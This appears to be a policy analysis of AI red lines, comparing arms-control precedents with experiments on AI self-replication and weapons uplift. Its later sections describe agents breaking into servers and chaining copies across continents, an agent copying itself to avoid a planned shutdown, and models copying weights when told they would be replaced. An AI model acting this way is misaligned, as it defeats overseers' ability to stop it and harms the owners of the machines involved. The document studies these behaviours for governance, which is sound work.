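In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the costs of the two. He defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable. A rule costs more to write but less to follow and apply, so it makes more sense for conduct that comes up often, and a standard for situations that are rare and unlike each other.

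Kaplow's analysis favours standards for rare events, but a court can't usefully supply a standard's content after an irreversible AI catastrophe. The conduct that a government would regulate is also much more common than the catastrophe, because companies train models, give agents access to tools and release new versions all the time. Precise rules for these activities could be worth the expense of writing them, even if they match the danger only roughly.

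Both arguments work better for some proposed lines than for others. "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" has no obvious degrees, so rival governments could recognise it as a limit without agreeing on a theory of risk. A limit on computing power does have degrees, but governments could agree on a number and revise it as developers learn to do more with less computing power. A line at "substantial uplift" has degrees and no number, so each government could set "substantial" just above whatever its own companies had already released.

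## Precedents: how earlier bans were defined and checked

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, but they have defined the limits in different ways. Two treaties forbid chemical and biological weapons based on the intended use of the materials. The nuclear test ban forbids an event, a nuclear explosion. American nuclear regulators set a level of risk that reactors should stay below, and diplomats are still arguing about what to forbid in autonomous weapons. These definitions largely determined what inspectors could check.

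### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes, applied through lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

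The drafters needed a test of this kind because many poisons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. An inspector at a plastics factory can't tell just by looking what the factory intends to do with its chemicals, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may keep no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. Companies must declare production above fixed amounts, such as 30 tonnes a year for a Schedule 3 chemical. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit plants and compare the equipment and records with the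 declarations.

For a listed chemical, two outsiders would nearly always reach the same verdict. But the lists go out of date. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent, and the member states did not agree to add that family of chemicals until 2019. The purpose test covered the gap, because poisoning somebody is never a permitted purpose. It also covered chlorine, which is too common to list. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

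The Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations and inspections are process rules, but they have not replaced its ban, because investigators could find Syria in breach without identifying a procedural violation. Detection before the harm was much less reliable. Syria had already gone through the whole procedure, joining in 2013 and handing over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another's territory, but none ever has. The members' main sanction against Syria was to suspend its voting rights in the OPCW.

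A purpose test would be weaker for an AI developer than for a chemical company. A factory can show that its amount of phosgene matches its output of plastics. A developer can always say that its model's toxicology abilities are meant for doctors, and there is no quantity to check against that purpose, because one model can answer any number of questions. The test would still work as a ban on what users do with a model. The lists of chemicals may transfer better to AI. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the OPCW began listing possible misuses of AI for chemical weapons in a report of March 2026. A legislature could use such a list to name abilities with little peaceful use, though the list will lag behind the technology.

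### Biological weapons: the same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose. Its members may not develop or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention has no schedules, no inspectors and no counterpart to the OPCW. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

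The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, expanded its weapons programme after signing and hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's extent mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

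Members then tried to add a verification protocol. A group began negotiating in 1995, and by spring 2001 its chairman had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some other facilities. A new organisation would have made short-notice visits to a random selection of them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not help them detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, and members have never agreed on a replacement.

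The American objection had a sound technical basis. Quantity means little because a vial of seed culture can fill a fermenter in days. The same fermenters make vaccines, and a violator can sterilise them before inspectors arrive. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (*The New York Times*, September 2001) reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether it could be done. Officials called this defensive research. Another government could reasonably have suspected otherwise, which shows how hard it is to apply the purpose test to a state that keeps its work secret.

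Inspections can be useful even though they usually don't prove a violation. When British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, they could not prove one, but they saw an explosives test chamber that a drug company had no reason to own. Regular visits would have forced the Soviet authorities to maintain a false story at dozens of sites for years. It is impossible to know whether that would have stopped the programme, but it would surely have made it more expensive.

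An AI model resembles a pathogen more than a nerve agent, because a thief needs only one copy of the file, further copies cost almost nothing, and the equipment that runs it also has ordinary uses. An AI treaty modeled on the weapons conventions would probably be hard to verify for the same reasons as the biological convention, even if its text were copied from the chemical one.

### The nuclear test ban: an event that other countries can hear

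The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define an explosion. Early in the talks the nuclear powers wanted exemptions for small tests, with proposed limits ranging from the equivalent of about two kilograms of TNT to a hundred tonnes or more. In 1995 the United States and France dropped this position and backed a ban on tests of any yield. The negotiators then left the term undefined, since any definition would have prompted arguments over which experiments fell just outside it.

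The main nuclear powers accepted a reading called zero yield, under which an experiment counts as an explosion if it is supercritical. In a lump of plutonium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation of splits causes a larger one, the chain reaction grows and the experiment is supercritical. If each generation is smaller than the last, the reaction dies out and the experiment is subcritical. Subcritical experiments also release a little nuclear energy, despite the name zero yield, but weapons laboratories still run them and regard them as lawful. A physicist inside the laboratory can tell exactly whether an experiment was supercritical.

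The nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network has to detect explosions from a distance. Its more than 300 working stations pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive gas. When North Korea first tested a device in 2006, with a yield under a kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT), seismic stations detected it immediately. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the test. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes (a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb) anywhere, and smaller ones in some regions. A country can weaken the signal considerably by setting off a device in a large underground cavity.

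The treaty's limit is zero yield, far below what the monitoring network can detect. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. He published no evidence, Russia denied the claim, and the stations' data could not settle the matter. On-site inspections might, but members can order them only once the treaty is in force. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

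Supporters reply that the undetectable tests matter least. A country without nuclear experience would learn little from a blast too small to detect, and one with experience already has data from earlier tests. The record supports them. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly conducted any. An AI red line could tolerate a similar gap if someone showed that an undetected crossing would be minor, which would not be true of the Beijing line on deception.

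### Nuclear safety goals: a tolerable risk turned into procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed nuclear power, so it had to decide how much risk from reactors was acceptable. Its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) set limits relative to risks that people already face. The chance that a reactor accident would promptly kill someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in any other accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was 5 in 10 million a year. The commission set a similar 0.1% limit for cancer.

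No one can measure a risk that small, so the NRC worked backwards to the reactor accidents that could cause it. It set a target for core damage, meaning overheating that ruins the reactor's fuel, of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. For large, early releases of radioactivity, the staff used 1 in 100,000. If about 3% of nearby residents would die promptly after such a release, each resident's yearly risk is 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million, which is under the limit.

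Even the core-damage figure is too small to confirm from experience. By the formula for clean records in the theory section, the industry would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That would take about 94 American reactors more than three centuries. Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although the figure combines very different designs. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors. Risk models tend to understate this kind of correlated failure.

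An operator does not break a regulation if its plant's calculated risk of core damage exceeds the target of 1 in 10,000. Inspectors enforce design requirements, operating limits, maintenance schedules and staff training. Since 1998, however, NRC staff have used the target to judge whether an operator may relax a requirement. A change that would noticeably raise the calculated risk at a plant already near the target will have trouble getting approval.

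The NRC and its predecessor had regulated reactors through designs and procedures for decades before 1986, when the commission added a numerical goal to check whether those rules were strict enough, so the rules did not grow out of the goal. The check required records of how often pumps and valves fail, and a limited set of designs to apply them to. AI regulators have neither, so they could copy the 0.1% goal but not the steps that connect it to a piece of equipment.

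### Autonomous weapons: a dispute over "meaningful human control"

Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator are the closest of these cases to AI red lines, and the Global Call includes a ban on using them without human control among its examples. Diplomats began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text.

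Campaigners proposed that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Few governments openly oppose the idea, but governments disagree about what counts as meaningful control. A soldier who approves every target on a screen is clearly in control. An officer who tells a drone to attack only tanks, inside a marked area, for the next twenty minutes, without supervising it further, may be in control too. In May 2025, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law of war does not always require direct control. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, replied that someone has to weigh the likely harm to civilians at the time of the attack, and that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

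The chairman's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia called the term subjective. The United States said governments interpret such phrases differently and existing law contains no such requirement. It asked for specific measures instead. Article 36, a British non-profit, replied that the phrase was shorthand and that the draft was already spelling out what it meant.

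The draft did become more specific. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the group of governmental experts that runs the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, along with a way to switch the weapon off in time. An outsider with access to a weapon's settings could check most of these.

As the measures became clearer, the obligation behind them weakened during drafting, years before any authority could have tried to enforce it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control. By December 2025 the experts had written that such control "is needed", and that states "should" ensure it through the listed measures. The outright prohibitions covered weapons that nobody could use lawfully,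 which the law of war already forbids. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, calls a similar formula from 2023 "rather tautological". Much of the remaining text sets process rules on legal reviews, testing, training and incident reporting.

The scope also shrank, because the December 2025 definition includes the word "identify". Austria had warned that a definition limited to weapons able to identify targets, as well as select and engage them, would cover just one of the five loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) in the chairman's examples.

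Vague wording was only one obstacle. In September 2026 the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This was the sort of specific measure the American delegation had asked for. The final report also left out earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The United States and Britain had resisted such terms in 2023 too, as Boulanin notes, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces.

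The review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the text was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became "an instrument", and after Russian objections "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed. The members now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument whose legal force they have not settled. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief insisted a binding agreement is still possible, while the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

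A better definition would probably not have changed the result, because Russia objected to negotiating at all. The consensus rule let Russia block the talks, but the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, could start separate ones. A treaty without Russia and the United States would still leave out two of the countries most determined to avoid restrictions. Compliance would also be hard to check, even if every country signed. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can differ only in a software setting, and the wreckage after a strike won't show which it was.

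### What the precedents prove about AI

The Global Call's organisers argue that history shows red lines are feasible, and they cite eight agreements. The dates and tonnages they give are broadly right, and the list shows that rivals can sign binding rules, since the superpowers agreed on the biological weapons ban during the Cold War. The list is weaker evidence that such rules can be defined and checked. The organisers cite the biological convention without mentioning the Soviet programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them. The UN declaration on human cloning isn't binding, and 34 countries voted against it. The High Seas Treaty is a conservation agreement that works largely through protected areas and impact assessments. The organisers also leave out the biological convention's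 failed verification protocol, the test ban that never came into force and the talks on autonomous weapons.

The best precedent may be the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made them, substitutes were available, and anyone could measure them in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

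The bans that outsiders could check had at least one of three features: a physical object to count or sample, a small number of possible violators, or an event visible from far away.

| Case | Physical object | Possible violators | Visible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Stocks, plants and residues | Governments and several thousand declared plants | An attack, but not production |
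| Biological weapons | Small cultures and dual-use equipment | Any well-equipped laboratory | An outbreak, which may look natural |
| Nuclear tests | Device hidden underground | A handful of states | Explosions above about 500 tonnes |
| Reactor accidents | Plants open to inspectors | About 94 US reactors | A melted core, after the fact |
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not its settings | Many armies and manufacturers | The strike, but not who approved it |
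| Frontier AI | Chips and data centres, but not a model's abilities | Few developers, many users | Some acts by AI systems, but not abilities |

The strongest point in favour of enforcing a ban on frontier AI is the small number of possible violators. Training the most capable models takes large data centres and specialised chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors would know roughly where to look, and proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start with those facilities and chips. This advantage shrinks after training, because if a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a possible violator.

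Earlier bans are a poorer match for AI in what inspectors can physically examine. An inspector can count chips, but a chip running a dangerous model looks the same as one running a harmless model. The OPCW has the same problem with dual-use equipment, but it can sample the chemicals, which have a fixed structure that any laboratory can confirm. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing the model, which gives much less certain results.

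Of the proposed red lines, the ban on self-replication is most like the test ban, because an AI system that copies itself to an outside machine can leave traces. A model's abilities produce nothing comparable to a seismic signal. The comparison holds only if somebody has placed sensors on the machines that would receive the copy.

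## Experiments: testing the ban on self-replication

Researchers have tested AI systems for self-replication since 2023. Some concluded that AI had already crossed this red line, while others, testing stronger models, found little risk. They disagreed largely because they defined replication differently. It should still be the easiest of the proposed red lines to define, because a second copy of the system is either running or not.

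An AI agent consists of a model and a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. Copying the agent means copying the model's weights and the program to a new place and starting them there. This is ordinary work for a system administrator, and companies sell AI agents partly to do such work.

### A literal copy

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, counted a replication as successful if a running system, without human intervention, created a separate copy that had the same functionality and kept running. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download. A copy that relied on a company's closed model would not be independent, because it would stop working if the company switched off its servers.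 One agent ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both mid-sized models from 2024.

The researchers gave each agent access to its own files and told it to replicate itself on "the local device". The surrounding program also reminded the model never to give up until it had finished. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five of ten, and neither refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict.

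The copies in these trials ran on the same machine as the originals. The team had first copied agents between two computers on a local network, then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. Two agents on one computer are no harder to stop than one, since turning off the computer stops both.

In March 2025, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 agents built on open-weight models, with ten trials each. It required the copy to run on a separate "target device", which was a container (a walled-off software environment) on the same physical server. The researchers supplied the computing power, the login details and the instruction to replicate. Eleven agents succeeded at least once, though the paper gives the number as nine in places. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials. An agent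 whose model was small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three of its ten trials.

One success in ten trials is an unreliable basis for deciding which systems have crossed a red line. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so two evaluators could run the same test on the same agent and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

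Both Fudan papers contradicted OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had rated the replication risk from their own, stronger models as minimal. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies' tests had failed to draw out what the models could do. That is probably part of the explanation, because the Fudan program made the model plan several steps ahead and list what it was missing. But the companies also set different tasks. DeepMind's included writing a program that spreads to undefended machines. OpenAI's evaluators inspected the runs that appeared to pass and rejected them because the models had silently skipped major parts of the task, in several cases by installing an easier model than the one requested. The second Fudan study counted a copy as successful if its two programs were running and it answered a greeting.

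The Fudan experiments are good evidence that open-weight models could install working AI agents by late 2024. The claim that these models had crossed a red line is much weaker, because most people who worry about replication mean a more durable kind.

### Copies that can support themselves

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already proposed a stricter definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things without help:

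- earn an income, honestly or by crime;
- turn its income or other assets into extra computing power;
- set itself up on new machines, weights and program included, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

By this definition, the Fudan agents had shown only half of the third ability and some of the fourth. The researchers had given them everything they would have needed the first two abilities to obtain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their first paper they left systems that buy their own computing power to future work.

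Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than full replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. That result is now out of date, but two of the team's decisions still matter for anyone writing a red line. When a model refused a task, the overseers edited its reply so that it appeared to agree, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The team also did not require a system to escape from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights.

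METR returned to the subject in 2024 with what it called the rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says the model concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Pan and colleagues quote METR's argument that a misbehaving agent can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and switch it off, and that replication raises this limit. On this view, a second copy matters only if it makes the system harder to stop, so the copy on the same computer in the first Fudan paper matters little.

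OpenAI's first safety framework set a similarly high bar. A model could reach its critical level by being able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Developers have since given replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as a threshold for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

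### Splitting replication into tasks

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a benchmark called RepliBench. It divides replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, copying them onto a new machine, and continuing to run there. These stages contain 20 families of tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

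According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The scoring is generous because a model gets credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that fails 93% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. This is a sensible way to measure what a model might manage if it could keep trying, but it is less informative about an escape, where a failed attempt may alert somebody.

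The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The Institute warns that models remained "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a model replicating itself in the real world would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The Institute adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

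The top models of 2025 were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there. Weaker models from 2024 copied themselves without much trouble in the Fudan experiments, probably because they only had to start a copy on a prepared machine, while the later stages of the Institute's tasks include keeping access to a machine over time.

Splitting replication into tasks lets a regulator see which abilities are improving and which are lagging, and lets evaluators test each one without building a system that actually spreads. But someone still has to decide whether a model crosses the red line if it averages 60%, or if it scores 90% on three stages and 10% on the fourth. Nobody had tested a model on the RepliBench sequence from start to finish, so the scores were little help with that decision.

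### Breaking in and copying across a network

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research demonstrated a full self-replication sequence, or most of one. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a practice server and install a working copy of an AI model and its program there. The agent had to find the server's weakness itself. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

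The researchers first tested open-weight models, which copied their own weights. They then ran the same test with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models couldn't copy themselves, because the companies keep the weights on their own servers, so the models copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

| Model | Released | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
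|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | – | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | – | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report success rates that leave out refusals, and the last column gives rates that include them. Which column matters depends on the kind of rule. A capability limit concerns what a model can do, so an evaluator should ignore refusals, as METR did in 2023. Under an outcome rule that forbids the act, GPT-5.4's refusals in 46 of its 82 runs would count in its favor. Refusals by an open-weight model would count for little, since the Institute notes that people can remove such a model's safeguards quickly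 and cheaply.

Success rates rose sharply within months. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs that it did not refuse. By the formula for clean records in the theory section, this rules out a success rate above about 3.5% for that model on that test. Its successor GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded a third of the time. Claude's rate rose from 16% to 81% in three months. A certificate that a developer's models cannot self-replicate would have been out of date within months.

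The team also ran a chain in which each copy attacked the next machine. They started one agent, running Qwen3.6-27B, on a computer in Canada and did not intervene again. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. In a more controlled version with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

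These results have replaced the Fudan ones because the agents obtained the new machines themselves and the copies ended up on different continents. They still fall well short of an AI system surviving on the open internet. Each practice server had one easily exploited weakness and no defences behind it. It also had the expensive type of chip that a large model needs, which most poorly defended computers lack. Nobody was trying to detect the agents or shut them down, and the agents never had to pay for anything.

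### One model under several definitions

Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest model in the Palisade test, and whether it crossed the red line depends entirely on how the line is defined. The table compares it with Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model.

| What counts as crossing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a working AI agent on a machine it broke into | Over: 29 of 36 runs | Over: 16 of 48 runs |
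| Creates a running copy of itself (the Fudan definition) | Under: it copied Qwen | Over: it copied its own weights |
| Earns money, obtains computers, installs itself and adapts (METR's definition) | Not shown: it obtained a computer but earned nothing | Not shown, for the same reason |
| Copies itself without an explicit prompt (the Institute's definition) | Under: the researchers told it to | Under: the researchers told it to |

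The second row is the most awkward for a legislator, because under the literal definition the weaker model crosses the red line and the stronger one doesn't. The Beijing signatories' broader wording, which also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, doesn't help much, because the Qwen model that Opus installed was less able than Opus.

Opus can copy a model but has no access to its own weights. If someone stole those weights from Anthropic and ran them elsewhere, Opus could presumably copy itself as it copied Qwen, crossing the literal line without any change in the model. Applying the literal definition to a closed model therefore tests how well the company protects the weights. That is worth testing, but a rule about it is a security requirement, and so a process rule.

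Legislators could drop the word "itself" and ban the ability to install any AI model on a new machine. Both models in the table would then violate the ban, as would many ordinary coding assistants. It would also cover models that anybody can already download, and no authority can recall those files. By the Fudan count, models released as early as mid-2024 have this ability.

The remaining option is to forbid the act of self-replication rather than the ability. Stuart Russell proposed this in 2024, in a passage that Pan and colleagues quote. He would prohibit attempts whether or not they succeed, because an attempt already indicates unacceptable intent. He thought attempts would be relatively easy to define and to check for automatically, at least in simple cases. The experiments support that claim, since in every trial the researchers could tell from the logs what the agent had tried to do,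 although they had told it to replicate itself.

### Does an instruction count as approval?

The Beijing line concerns copying without "explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials at Fudan and Palisade, researchers instructed the systems to replicate, which is explicit approval. If a system crosses the line only by acting against human wishes, then no system crossed it in these trials, and the researchers showed only that the systems were capable of crossing it.

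In their second paper, Pan and colleagues defend the instruction as a way to keep control over the experiments, and say that it simulates an order from a criminal. In their first paper, they say the order could also come from text hidden in a web page that the agent reads. A criminal who gives the order is a human who has explicitly approved the copying, so a ban on unapproved replication, read literally, would not cover a deliberate release. Air and colleagues distinguish a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative.

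The human's role varies from one definition to the next. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 wrote "approval or permission", which drops the requirement of assistance. The Fudan team excluded human intervention during the run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests whether a model can deploy a complete replica on other machines without human supervision, including under repeated threats of termination. The UK Institute describes models that nobody has explicitly prompted. The same act can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, an engineer who tells an agent to copy itself and then leaves has prompted and approved the copy but isn't supervising it.

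The term "assistance" is also unclear. The Fudan researchers did not help during the trials, but they prepared the target and provided the login details. If this counts as assistance, the Fudan agents did not cross the Beijing line. The Palisade researchers gave less help, although they chose a server with a weakness.

The Beijing text also leaves open whether one human approval can cover many copies. In the chain from Canada to India, a human approved the whole sequence with one instruction, which each copy passed on to the next. The copy in Finland received its orders from another AI system, so a lawyer could argue either that it had human approval or that it had none.

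A few experiments have tried to remove the instruction to replicate. In one of the Fudan scenarios, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to analyse a notice about a system upgrade and to try to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work. According to the notice, the old version would shut down permanently because of its self-replication risk. In the trial they describe, the agent copied itself to another server. The team accurately presents this as replication without an explicit instruction, but someone had asked the agent to keep the system running, and a human administrator with the same request might also have started a second copy. On the other hand, the notice made it fairly plain that the people in charge did not want the old system to replicate. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether the agent had implied approval.

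Air and colleagues cite two other experiments on whether models try to replicate. In one, more than half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In the other, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that developers would replace them. The UK Institute nevertheless said in its trends report there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The experiments are compatible with that statement if "spontaneously" excludes situations that researchers designed to tempt the model, but a regulator would have to decide whether a violation in such a test counts.

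Much of this difficulty goes away if the rule specifies whose approval matters, and the obvious choice is the owner of the machine that receives the copy. An investigator can ask the owner, and a criminal can't give approval on the owner's behalf. Under this version, a chain of copies like Palisade's on strangers' servers would break the rule at every step, no matter who gave the first order or which model's weights the agent installed. A coding assistant that sets up a model on its customer's server at the customer's request would not break the rule.

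The owner's consent is not a useful test when an agent copies itself inside its developer's own data centre. The developer owns every machine there, and its agents may start thousands of copies a day as part of normal work. An inspector could identify an unapproved copy only if the company recorded who authorised each one.

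## Experiments: measuring whether AI helps people build weapons

Investigators can check whether an AI system has copied itself by looking for the copy. Checking whether AI helps people build weapons is harder, because it requires comparing what people achieve with AI to what they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same attempt, so researchers randomly assign people to groups with and without AI and treat the difference between the groups' results as the uplift from AI.

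Researchers can express the uplift from AI as a ratio or as a difference. If 5% of novices complete a task without AI and 10% complete it with AI, the uplift is a factor of two, or five percentage points. The two measures can give opposite impressions. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a factor of ten but less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rise from 50% to 60% is a factor of only 1.2, but ten more people succeed out of every hundred who try.

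The contrast between absolute and relative increases matters for weapons because building one takes many steps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that a person with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and concludes that AI help with some steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. That is right about the absolute increase, but the relative increase can be large. If AI raised the chance on three of the seven steps from 50% to 75%, the chance of finishing would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.6%. Among 1,000 people who tried, about 26 would succeed instead of 8. How much that should worry a government depends on how many people try, which no uplift experiment can measure.

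### Four choices behind the word "substantial"

The Beijing signatories wanted to forbid systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Testing a model against that wording would first require four choices.

One question is whose ability to measure. There are many novices, but most are so far from being able to build a weapon that even a large improvement would not be enough. There are few experts, but they may need only a little help. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students in 2024, accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, although the effects were not statistically significant.

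Would-be attackers will not volunteer for a study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees described using students or professionals as stand-ins for attackers, whose motives and resources are different. Uplift also depends on experience with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

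Uplift also depends on what the comparison group may use. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot offers bad actors nothing that a search engine couldn't find, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. A trial can test who is right, but search engines now put AI summaries at the top of their results. Researchers have to block these summaries to create a group without AI, and that group no longer resembles the public.

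A developer might prefer to compare its new model with the previous one, because people can already use the old one. If each model raised success by a factor of 1.2 over its predecessor, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply success by about six. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

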